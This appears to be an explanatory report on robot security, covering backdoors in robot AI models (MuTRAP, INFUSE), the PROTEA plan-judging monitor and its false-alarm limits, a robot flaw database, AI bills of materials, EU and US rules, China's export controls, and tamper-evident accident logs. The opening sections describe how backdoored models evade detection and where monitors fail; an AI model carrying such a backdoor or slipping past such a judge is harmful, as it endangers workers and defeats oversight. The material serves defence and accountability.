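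Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Patel that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party with expertise in kitchens or warehouses. In the warehouse example, the integrator is that third party, and an attacker could reach the add-on through the integrator's training data.

The same group developed a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model to judge the robot's plan. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. The judge then considers one action at a time, with a record of what earlier actions changed in the room. This helps when each step seems harmless but the combination is not, as when a robot puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and then throws the box away.

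To test the judges, the researchers inserted 91 hand-written harmful behaviours into household plans drawn from a set of 750. They measured recall, the share of malicious plans the judge caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. When the judges read the whole plan at once, Grok-3-mini had a recall of 95.5% and Phi-4 only 50.7%. PROTEA's step-by-step method substantially improved recall for Phi-4 and two other weaker judges. For Grok-3-mini, it left recall almost unchanged but lowered precision from 92.9% to 68.9%, so nearly a third of the alarms were false. The model treated some actions, such as walking towards a bin, as sinister when it viewed them in isolation.

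False alarms would be a bigger problem in normal use, where malicious plans are rare. Suppose a backdoor affects one plan in 10,000, and the judge wrongly stops 1% of harmless plans. The judge would raise about 100 false alarms for every malicious plan, and staff would soon be tempted to ignore its alarms.

PROTEA needs a trustworthy judge and an accurate description of the room. The published test used plans into which the researchers had inserted harmful behaviours, not plans from a planner with a MuTRAP backdoor. The judge also needs a written plan to examine, but a VLA with an INFUSE backdoor may produce only movements.

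### What the robot flaw database counts

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software on 2 December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the database's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November, found that an attacker could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably need some existing access to the machine, such as a user account.

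Only 255 records are specific to robots, so the 79.1% mostly describes drones and AI software. Of the robot records, 167 concern flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but this figure is not a count of injuries or attacks.

The database had confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some flaws without a confirmed fix may have been repaired. In August, The Hacker News described the fixed software versions for Unitree's G1 EDU as unverified, although Unitree had already repaired its key service. Part of the gap may come from how companies publish repairs. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see the corrected code, while a robot maker can repair closed firmware without announcing it. The figures still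 matter because buyers can't rely on unconfirmed repairs.

Published flaws are a biased sample because they depend on what researchers choose to examine and can afford. Laflamme and a colleague paid for their Go2 themselves and spent seven days on it. An industrial robot that costs far more and has a restrictive service contract will attract fewer such projects. IOActive found the flaws it reported in 2017 only because its researchers chose to examine more than a dozen robots. A maker with no published flaws may have secure products, or products that nobody has tested. A maker that rewards researchers for reporting flaws may look worse than one that ignores their reports.

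This problem is older than the new database. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) described an earlier collection and stressed that flaws matter especially in machines that act on the physical world. In a robotics forum discussion of that project, also titled *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, one developer objected that the US national database had few robot entries simply because people had not submitted them. Counts also don't measure how many robots are at risk, since one record can concern a laboratory prototype and another a software library used in thousands of machines.

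VicOne helped to build the new database, and the Robotic Hacking Village, the community's event, lists the researchers behind VicOne LAB R7 as its organisers. According to VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the laboratory can also assign official identification numbers to flaws in robots. VicOne sells security services to robot makers and operators, including help with European rules, and advertises that it has found more than 180 previously unknown flaws. The company therefore benefits if buyers see robots as insecure. This is a reason to check how the group selected and classified the database's records, though it does not make them false.

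### What bills of materials, signatures and attestations prove

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's software components with their versions and suppliers. Standard formats such as SPDX and CycloneDX let a computer search it, so an operator can quickly find the robots that contain a faulty library. An SBOM contains only what its author declared, so it may omit components, and software with a complete SBOM can still be dangerous. US authorities also want parts lists as part of their restrictions on foreign-made robots.

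An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) lists models and datasets as well as software. For a fine-tuned VLA, it should name the exact base model, the recordings used and any add-ons. When someone discovers altered recordings, the buyer can use the dataset entry to find where to look, but the entry does not show that the recordings were sound.

Signing the weights links such a list to a specific file. The model provider computes the file's hash and signs it, and the integrator checks both, as a robot does with a signed update. A match shows that the file has not changed since someone with the provider's key signed it. The check would detect weights that an attacker had replaced on a download site. But if the provider had unknowingly trained a backdoored model, the signature would still be valid. Fine-tuning produces a new file, so the integrator has to sign that one separately.

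A build attestation is a signed statement that process *P* turned inputs with hashes *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ into an output file with hash *h*. A buyer can use it to check that a library came from the supplier's official build system rather than an employee's laptop. Other people can sometimes repeat an ordinary software build and compare the result. Repeating the training of a large model is expensive and may not give identical weights, so the buyer has to trust the system that signed the statement. An accurate attestation can still list a poisoned dataset, because a hash identifies the data without showing whether it is safe to use.

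### Finding the robots that use a faulty model

Suppose an operator has 120 robots in four halls, and a model provider announces that version 2 of its base model, B2, contains a backdoor. The operator first searches the robots for files with B2's hash and finds none. This doesn't rule out the backdoor, because the integrator has fine-tuned every copy, and changing even one weight changes a file's hash.

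The operator needs to know each model's ancestors. If *m*(*r*) is the model on robot *r*, and *A*(*m*) is the set containing that model and every model it came from, the affected robots are those for which B2 belongs to *A*(*m*(*r*)). The AI BOMs give these answers:

| Robots | Model on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in hall 1 | G, fine-tuned from B2 | Affected |
| 30 in hall 2 | A compressed copy of G | Affected, but the record names only G as its parent |
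| 20 in hall 3 | H, fine-tuned from the older B1 | Unaffected, if the provider is right that the fault began with B2 |
| 30 in hall 4 | A hosted model, "current version" | Unknown |

A search for direct descendants of B2 would find only the 40 robots in hall 1. Following the links further back adds the 30 in hall 2. The operator then compares the records with the model hashes the robots report and finds that five robots in hall 3 missed their last update and still run G. This brings the total to 75.

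The operator should stop those 75 robots and treat the 30 in hall 4 as affected until their provider supplies a dated version history. INFUSE shows that fine-tuning G again on clean recordings would not reliably repair it. The integrator needs a base model not derived from B2 and has to repeat the acceptance tests on it. Before deleting G, the operator should save a copy with its hash, because an investigator may need to rerun it.

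If the fault were in a small add-on, as in MuTRAP, a search for the base model would include robots that don't use the add-on and could miss robots that use it with another version of the base model. The bill of materials therefore has to list add-ons as separate components.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, including robots. It excludes products made exclusively for defence and some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices. Most of its requirements will apply from 11 December 2027, so a buyer in late 2026 can't yet rely on them.

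From that date, a robot maker will have to assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws and give it secure default settings. It must exercise due diligence over components from other suppliers, including open-source ones, and report any flaw it finds in a component to whoever maintains it. It must also handle flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. The Act requires an SBOM that covers at least the components the product uses directly. Authorities can ask for the SBOM, but the maker does not have to give it to customers. Breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

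The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its robot, or of a severe incident affecting the robot's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to the responsible national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy being available, and a final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The maker must also inform affected users.

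"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A researcher who demonstrates an attack on their own two vacuum cleaners does not trigger the reporting duty. Finding a dormant backdoor in a base model might not trigger it either. But if an attacker had slipped the model into the maker's update channel, the maker might have to report a severe incident.

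The Act does not explicitly require an AI BOM. Its definition of an SBOM covers software components, and it defines software as computer code, so it is arguable whether model weights belong in the list. It also doesn't require makers to name parent models or training datasets. A maker could therefore list the library that loads a VLA and omit where the VLA came from, although it would still have to consider the model in its risk assessment. A university that publishes a base model free of charge, outside any commercial activity, doesn't take on a manufacturer's duties, which fall on the company that builds the model into a robot and sells it. Liability law separately determines whether a component maker must compensate an injured worker.

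The Act covers remote data processing by hosted services only if the robot maker designed the software, or had it developed under its responsibility, and the robot could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A maker's own fleet server or cloud planner will often meet that test. A general-purpose planner that the operator rents separately from another company usually won't, although EU rules on network security may apply to that company. The operator of hall 4 would therefore need a contract that requires the provider to keep a dated version history and disclose which base model each version came from.

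## Barring foreign-made robots from the market

The Cyber Resilience Act will impose the same security duties on robot makers wherever they are based. The United States now also restricts robots by origin, and since 28 July 2026 it has barred new models of most foreign-produced mobile robots, however secure they are. A maker can still sell new models there if it builds them in the United States from mostly American parts or obtains an exemption from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

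### How the Covered List keeps a robot out

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio and telecommunications equipment. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. Under a 2019 law, the FCC publishes the Covered List of equipment and services that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security or the safety of Americans. FCC rules forbid authorising equipment on the list, and every applicant must certify that its product is not covered. Companies that sell covered robots without authorisation risk fines and seizure of the goods, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

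The first entries, in March 2021, named Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025 the list has also included whole categories of foreign-produced goods. Drones came first, followed by household routers in March 2026 and robots and power inverters in July. The FCC can't add a category on its own initiative. In its notice on robots, the FCC (2026) acted on a national security determination it had received the day before from a group of government agencies convened by the White House.

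The determination found two unacceptable risks: a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security, and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure. It warned that hostile actors could use robots' data to watch Americans, or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the determination cited three incidents as evidence: an early-2026 flaw that exposed thousands of home robots, a 2025 attack that could spread between Unitree robots, and the reported backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs.

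These incidents match flaws that researchers or an owner found and published, and the public accounts do not show that a foreign government exploited any of them. K&L Gates also says that as many as 7,000 of the exposed home robots were in American homes, but the date and details suggest that this is the DJI Romo case, in which the devices were spread over 24 countries. The incidents are good evidence that robots can be insecure, but weaker evidence that the country of manufacture is the cause.

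### Which machines count as advanced robotic devices

Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition, which covers a "mechanical mobile device" that meets all of these conditions:

- **Ground movement.** It can travel, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- **Operation at a distance.** It works away from a human operator or supervisor, using commands, sensor data or both. A humanoid steered by a remote human helper can therefore qualify, as can an autonomous one.
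- **Weight.** It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. A small vacuum cleaner can exceed the limit because of its dock.
- **Sensor.** It has at least one sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- **Network link.** It has a wired or wireless component capable of at least 200 kilobits a second in either direction. The amount of data the robot actually sends doesn't matter, so a robot that sends only short status reports over ordinary Wi-Fi still meets this condition.
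- **Software.** Software controls its navigation or movement, perception, data collection or remote command. This includes model weights, and the software can run on the robot or elsewhere, so moving a VLA to a data centre does not take the robot outside the definition.

The definition excludes road vehicles covered by separate rules, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices, and fixed robots intended for industrial or medical use. On 20 August the FCC clarified that guided vehicles in warehouses may be covered even if they only follow set paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

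### What makes a robot foreign-produced

A robot is foreign-produced unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules, which the US government wrote for its own purchasing. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) cites the regulation that raises this threshold to 75% in 2029. K&L Gates gives 70%, but Morrison Foerster and Crowell & Moring agree with Sidley.

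Suppose a company in Ohio assembles a robot from $12,000 of American parts, $5,000 of Japanese parts and $3,000 of Chinese parts. The American share is 60%, so the robot is foreign-produced. Replacing every Chinese part with a Japanese one would not help, because parts from allies count as foreign. If the company instead replaced $1,500 of the Japanese parts with American ones at the same price, the American share would rise to 67.5% and the robot would pass until the threshold increases, even if it kept all its Chinese parts, including the cameras and the radio.

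The origin of a machine's software does not affect whether the machine counts as foreign-produced, although its model weights help determine whether it is an advanced robotic device. A robot built in Ohio from American parts could send its camera images to a planner in China without falling under this entry.

Under a separate rule, the FCC has since 13 October 2026 refused to authorise certain products with logic-bearing components, such as chips, from companies named on the Covered List. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC has already stopped the sale of two products containing chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The rule does not cover components from companies not on the list.

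The Buy American rules generally waive the 65% requirement for commercially available off-the-shelf products, which are, broadly, goods sold unmodified in substantial quantities. A mass-market robot vacuum assembled in the United States from Chinese parts might therefore qualify as domestic. Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster both describe this exception, but K&L Gates, summarizing the FCC's published answers, presents the 65% threshold as a condition for every device. A maker that relied on the exception without asking the FCC would take a considerable risk.

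| New model | Does it meet the robot definition? | Is it foreign-produced? | Can it get authorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid assembled in China | Yes | Yes | Only with an exemption |
| Nine-pound robot vacuum assembled in Vietnam for an American brand | Yes | Yes, because the brand's nationality is irrelevant | Only with an exemption |
| Fixed factory arm made in Japan and run by a VLA | No, because it can't move around | Yes, but this doesn't matter | This entry does not prevent it |
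| Wheeled robot assembled in Ohio with 40% American parts | Yes | Yes, unless the off-the-shelf exception applies | Only with an exemption, unless the exception applies |

The factory arm may use the same cameras, model and network connection as the wheeled robot, and a hijacked arm could injure a worker just as badly. If the maker mounted the arm on a mobile base, as in the warehouse example, the new machine would be covered. Morrison Foerster warns that robots sold as fixed but designed for repositioning are borderline cases.

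### What companies can still sell, use and update

The measure doesn't affect robots that people already own. Companies can continue to import and sell models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and federal agencies can buy and use robots as before, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Morgan Lewis notes that separate procurement rules may still restrict federal purchases. Robots that were still in development or awaiting approval on that date are not exempt, even if they were already in a warehouse.

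This protects existing customers but limits how much the measure can improve security. A badly designed robot authorised in June can stay on sale for years, while a more secure successor needs an exemption to enter the market.

Under rules in force since December 2025, companies cannot use the normal procedures for small changes to authorised equipment once it is on the Covered List. Without a waiver, a maker could not have sent even a security patch to robots already in American homes. On the day of the listing, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allowed software and firmware updates "that mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029, including those that fix flaws or keep a robot compatible with other systems. The FCC has extended similar waivers for drones and routers, but it has not promised to do the same for robots.

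It is less clear whether the waiver covers a new VLA that adds skills. A maker could argue that the update maintains the robot's functions, but teaching a humanoid to fold laundry does not obviously reduce harm to consumers. A provider that replaces a planner on its own server may not be changing the authorised robot, even though the new planner could alter the robot's behaviour more than a firmware patch would.

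The waiver excludes hardware changes, so a maker would need separate permission to add a secure chip for the robot's private key. In October 2026 the FCC granted the first such permission for an already authorised robot, according to *Covered List Roundup*. This was apparently the waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots that TechRadar reported in *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

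Researchers may still be able to import unauthorised robots for development under other exceptions. Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that the FCC has proposed reducing the limit on such imports from 4,000 units to 40.

### What an applicant for conditional approval must disclose

An exemption is called a conditional approval. Only the Department of War can grant one for robots, either for a single model or for a class of devices. Applicants must file by 1 January 2028, and an officer of the company has to certify that the information is complete and accurate. Morgan Lewis divides the required information into three parts:

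| Subject | Required information |
|---|---|
| Company | Full ownership structure, everyone with at least 5% of the equity, the nationality and residence of directors and executives, and any foreign government's ownership, funding or influence |
| Product and suppliers | A detailed bill of materials; the origin of every component, the design and the onboard software; who owns the intellectual property and supplies updates; factory and testing locations; dependence on each country and on sole suppliers |
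| Move to the United States | A dated manufacturing plan, the person responsible, current American production, and planned investment, hiring and factory space over one to five years |

An applicant must also explain why it does not already make the robot in the United States. If approved, it must report progress every quarter. A company that knowingly breaks the terms or materially misrepresents the facts loses its approval and cannot apply again. The department's decision is final, and the guidance sets no deadline for it.

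These disclosures would help an investigator identify suppliers, and the question about updates covers who can change the robot after its sale. But the list doesn't specifically require applicants to show where telemetry goes, who can watch the cameras, or whether one customer's login can reach another customer's robot. The department can request more information, and Morrison Foerster expects it to consider each product's security risks, but K&L Gates describes the process as leaning more towards commitments to manufacture in the United States than towards a purely technical security audit. Morrison Foerster thinks an applicant that relies heavily on China is very unlikely to succeed, even with a plan to move production.

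Thirteen makers had received approval by 30 October 2026, according to *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026), a German article that takes its count from another website. The Swedish company Husqvarna was first, on 9 September, with four lawnmower platforms. Most of the others make industrial and logistics robots. The only vacuum maker was Matic, a Californian start-up. Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, iRobot and Shark were not on the list, but this doesn't show that the department rejected them, because it is not publicly known which of them had applied.

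### Does the country of manufacture measure the risk?

The most persuasive security argument for barring foreign-made robots is that a maker can change a robot through its fleet server long after an inspector has tested it. A clean test offers little protection if a government can secretly order the maker to collect recordings or disable robots. An American court may also be unable to obtain evidence from a foreign company or enforce a judgment against it.

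However, the share of American parts is a poor measure of that kind of control. The entry covers a German company that builds robots in Bavaria, but a Chinese-owned company could avoid it by building robots in Ohio with enough American parts, even if staff in Shenzhen controlled the updates. Sidley compares the robot listing with a Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles, which depends on links to China or Russia. That rule takes effect in stages, from model year 2027 for software and 2030 for connectivity hardware, while the robot listing applied immediately and to every foreign country. A test based on who owns the maker, who can sign updates and who can read the data would better address the fear of espionage.

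Critics mainly object that a robot's exposure depends on where its data go and who can send it commands, not on who built it. An FCC official unintentionally supported this view by telling reporters that remote connectivity creates inherent security vulnerabilities, as Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026) reports. American companies' robots have remote connections too. The permissions that exposed vacuum cleaners from SharkNinja, an American company, were on servers rented from Amazon, and making the vacuums in the United States would not have changed them. Ghost Robotics, which makes the Vision 60, the robot dog that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer, is also American.

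A robot's country of origin therefore matters more for deliberate misuse by a state than for careless engineering. Most incidents on record resulted from careless engineering or cannot be distinguished from it. Requiring tests of the separation between customers' accounts would do more to address those flaws than calculating component costs. Such tests would do very little against a secret government order, so restrictions on suppliers may be justified even without a proven case of spying.

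The determination separately warns that reliance on foreign suppliers leaves the economy subject to "the whims of foreign entities" (quoted in *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here’s why*, 2026). A requirement for American parts does address this risk, since a foreign supplier can cut off deliveries without hacking anything. But it also shuts out new Japanese and German robots, which could replace Chinese ones in a crisis. Until American factories can meet demand, buyers may have fewer alternative suppliers than before.

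Critics also see the restrictions as protection for American industry. The application requirements support this view, since they include hiring targets and square feet of factory space, which are of little use in judging whether a robot leaks video. Sidley describes the approval process as industrial policy. Supporters can reply that domestic factories improve security, because an army or a hospital may need robots when imports stop. This argument is reasonable, but it also supports subsidies or tariffs and doesn't depend on foreign robots being easier to hack.

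Similar restrictions on drones may indicate how the robot measure will affect trade. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70% in a year after DJI was listed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. The robot measure may take longer to reduce sales because existing models remain available. TechRadar's *First drones, now robot vacuums* reports that some vacuum makers were unprepared for the measure and sought clarification.

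The entry names no country, but *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (Constantin, 2026) describes China as the real target. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese robot companies began assessing whether they could still launch products in the United States. Before the listing, Unitree had denied accusations of a backdoor and unauthorised data collection, but those denials can't establish what it might do under a future government order.

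### China's export licences for robots and their parts

Four months after the American listing, Beijing announced export restrictions. From 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need a licence to export certain legged and wheel-legged robots and related components, software and technology, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). The components include dexterous hands and integrated joints, which combine a motor with other parts of a robot's joint, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *China requires export licenses for legged robots, robot hands and joints* (2026).

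Beijing's official explanation resembles Washington's. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson says the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (闫, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The spokesperson calls the controls normal international practice that protects national security and supports non-proliferation. The timing suggests the controls may be retaliation, but does not prove it. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that Unitree's shares fell after the announcement, so investors evidently expected the controls to hurt the Chinese exporter as well as its foreign customers.

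Faisal (2026) reports in *China Imposes Export Controls on Legged Robots and Robot AI Software* that a complete robot needs a licence if it meets any one of seven performance thresholds. These include a weight of at least 80 kilograms with the battery or 65 without it, a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour, a range of at least 15 kilometres, stable operation in extreme heat or cold, and radio or satellite communication.

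Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) instead emphasises weight and suggests that small humanoids such as Unitree's R1 are below the limit. If Faisal's account is right, low weight alone does not exempt a robot, and almost every humanoid would need a licence if "radio" included ordinary Wi-Fi. Exporters need the exact wording of the official notice to know which robots require a licence.

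The controls on parts and software may affect more foreign companies than the limits on complete robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. lists Tesla's Optimus humanoid among the robots whose supply chains could be affected. Radar Digital's *China restricts exports of robots and robotics software* (2026) reports that the rules cover operating systems, simulators and AI training technology, even for humanoids that are exempt from the hardware controls. An operator abroad should therefore ask its Chinese supplier whether later software updates or new model weights will also need a licence.

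The Chinese measure is a licensing system, not a ban. The ministry says it will approve applications that meet the requirements, so the effect on supply depends on how quickly and predictably it does so. Even so, the announcement strengthens the American argument about dependence, because it shows that Beijing is willing to control the export of robot joints, even if it never refuses a licence.

Suppose an American warehouse uses a Chinese wheel-legged robot that the FCC authorised in 2025, and one of its joints breaks in January 2027. American rules still allow the operator to use the robot, and an identical replacement would not change the authorised design. But the supplier may now need a Chinese export licence to send the joint. A different joint from another country would not need that licence, but fitting it could count as a hardware change under the FCC's rules. The operator would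 be wise to buy spare parts before 29 December.

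## Recording what a robot did and why

An investigator can use a parts list to find out who supplied a robot's joint or its planner, but needs a record made at the time by the robot and its servers to find out what the robot did on the morning of an accident. Without that record, the six parties in the warehouse can go on blaming one another, because no evidence contradicts any of them.

### The ethical black box

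In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why the robot caused an accident. Winfield later argued in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require every robot to have one.

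Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that they typically keep the latest 17 to 25 hours, overwriting older data. Their value also depends on who controls them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that someone other than the airline builds and seals the recorder, and an independent investigator supervises its opening. It compares an operator's own log to a logbook that the crew writes.

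*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft standard for the recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each entry can hold motor commands and the positions the motors actually reached, camera frames, sound, battery level, Wi-Fi strength, and the robot's decision with its reason, but all of these are optional. The only required contents of a running entry are its times, its length and a checksum, which does not protect against deliberate changes.

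Even a copy of every calculation made by a vision-language-action (VLA) model would not give an investigator a reason in words for a robot's decision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that investigators would learn "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision" from the stored states of its ethical reasoning. That could work for a robot that follows explicit rules.

### What the mock accidents showed

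Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot in which a neighbour found an elderly man on his kitchen floor while a care robot wandered about. Two investigators who did not know the script compared the log with unreliable witness accounts and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS reports the same success in the full exercise in July 2022 and in a 2023 case about a toy robot dog whose behaviour a software virus had changed.

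The third exercise is the most informative because part of the recording failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two staged incidents involving a warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton. In the first, a colleague fell during a scuffle and accused the worker of pushing him. In the second, a box fell on the worker when the exoskeleton lost power. The recorder stored 12 values once a second, but a fault kept it from receiving any data from the muscle-activity sensors.

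In the second incident, every value in the log dropped to zero, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. In the first, the log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but without the muscle data they could not rule out a push. The log also held only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove. For a robot that carries out 50 actions a second, a recorder with that sampling rate would capture one action in 50.

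These three exercises show that a log can correct or support witnesses' accounts. They are weaker evidence of how much a log helps, because RoboTIPS reports no comparison with investigators who worked without one. The exoskeleton's maker also took part in the project and had no reason to hide anything. None of the exercises involved a company that wanted to alter its log or a robot run by a foundation model.

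### The IEEE 7001 transparency standard

Winfield also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. The standard distinguishes five groups with different needs: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it defines testable levels of transparency from 0 to 5.

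A warehouse operator could write these levels into a contract, for example by requiring a high level for investigators and a lower one for bystanders. IEEE 7001 does not set the level a particular robot must reach. It also doesn't specify a file format, so records from two robots at the same level may need different software to read.

### What the record of a foundation-model robot must hold

The 2022 draft has no dedicated fields for model weights, sampling settings or the delay of a remote server, although makers can add their own. For the warehouse robot, a useful record would contain these items:

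| Item | What it helps to establish | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: images, joint positions, force readings | What the model received, and whether something blocked the camera | Robot maker on the robot; operator on the site server |
| Instruction: original sound, transcript and subtasks | Whether speech recognition or the planner changed the task | Operator, speech service and the planner's provider |
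| Versions and hashes of models and software | Exactly which system was running | Integrator for the VLA; model provider for the planner; robot maker for the controller |
| Sampling settings, including the random seed | Whether a rerun should give the same output | Whoever runs the model: the operator for the VLA, the provider for the planner |
| Output actions | What the model told the robot to do | Operator on the site server; robot maker on the robot |
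| Local overrides: rejected chunks, force limits, emergency stops | Why the robot's movement differed from the output | Robot maker; operator for checks on the site server |
| Network delay: when each message left and arrived | Whether the robot acted on an old picture | The party at each end of the connection |
| Human interventions | Who was steering, and when control changed hands | The remote helper's employer; robot maker |
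| Clock source and possible error | The order of events across computers | Every party, for its own clock |

The sampling settings matter because a VLA that starts from random noise can produce different movements from the same picture and instruction. A computer generates that noise from a number called the random seed, so an investigator who has the seed can start a rerun from the same noise. A planner that writes text has similar settings, which control how often it chooses a less likely word. The customer of a hosted model may not see the seed or all of the settings.

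A small clock error can make logs show an effect before its cause. Suppose the site server's clock is 300 milliseconds behind the robot's, and a picture takes 100 milliseconds to arrive. The two logs will show the server receiving the picture 200 milliseconds before the robot took it. Each computer should therefore synchronise its clock with a trusted time source and record how far off the clock may be. The draft standard partly allows for clock differences by storing the robot's time alongside the recorder's.

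No single party in the warehouse holds the whole record. Each message needs an identifier that appears in every log, like the one in Ando's Action Proposal Contract, so that an investigator can join the pieces. Otherwise, the investigator has to match thousands of similar chunks by time alone.

### Making later changes detectable

A tamper-evident log is a record that lets others detect later changes or deletions. As a first step, the site server signs each action chunk, and the robot signs each entry about what it carried out. A valid signature links the entry to the signer's key, so the operator could not quietly replace a dangerous chunk with a harmless one and attribute it to the robot maker, but could still delete the entry.

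A hash chain makes deletions visible. Let *e*ᵢ be entry number *i*, and H a hash function like the one used for signed updates. The log stores a fingerprint for each entry, *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), which depends on both the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone alters or removes entry 500, *h*₅₀₀ and every later fingerprint no longer match the log's entries.

Checking a long chain takes time and requires the hashes of everything in between. A Merkle tree provides a shorter proof. The computer hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are *L*₁ to *L*₄, the root is H(H(*L*₁, *L*₂), H(*L*₃, *L*₄)). To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, its holder supplies the entry, *L*₄ and H(*L*₁, *L*₂). The checker computes *L*₃ from the entry, combines it with the two supplied hashes and compares the result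 with the root.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, these take up 640 bytes, compared with about 33.6 megabytes for the hashes of all the entries. If the robot logs one entry for each half-second chunk, a log this size covers about six days of continuous work.

Finally, the log needs an outside witness that keeps a copy of the root. *Traceable World State* (2026), which presents a log for robots, explains that this is necessary because an attacker who can replace the whole log and every outside checkpoint can compute a new chain with no internal errors. An insurer or a public authority could act as witness without seeing any of the robot's data. At one 32-byte root a minute, it would receive about 46 kilobytes a day. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software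 tools, instead places such checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain.

A dishonest log keeper could give the insurer one root and the regulator another, so the witnesses have to compare their roots. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed system for dividing responsibility, all parties hold the same root. Stolen keys are another danger. A 1997 report by Bellare and Yee, which *Agent Flight Recorder* cites, introduced "forward integrity" for audit logs. The logging computer regularly derives a new key from the old one by a calculation that nobody can reverse, then destroys the old key. An intruder who steals the current key cannot use it to forge entries made with earlier keys.

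Log entries from the minute before an accident are the hardest to protect. If the robot sends a root every 60 seconds, whoever controls the log may be able to rewrite up to 60 seconds of entries before the next root leaves the building. The robot should therefore send a root immediately after a collision or emergency stop. A power cut can prevent this and can also interrupt the last write to storage. The prototype in *Traceable World State* does not yet handle interrupted writes.

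### What a sound log cannot prove

An intact chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the log sealed them. If dust covered the camera, the log preserves a bad picture. If an intruder had taken control of the robot's computer, as Laflamme did with the Unitree G1, the robot could sign false entries with its genuine key.

Special hardware can narrow this second gap. A secure chip measures the running software and signs the result, which an independent party checks against the expected version. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes pairing this measurement with the operator's log, because the chip can confirm which platform wrote the log but not who authorised an action or why. The chip also can't detect whether someone has covered a sensor with tape.

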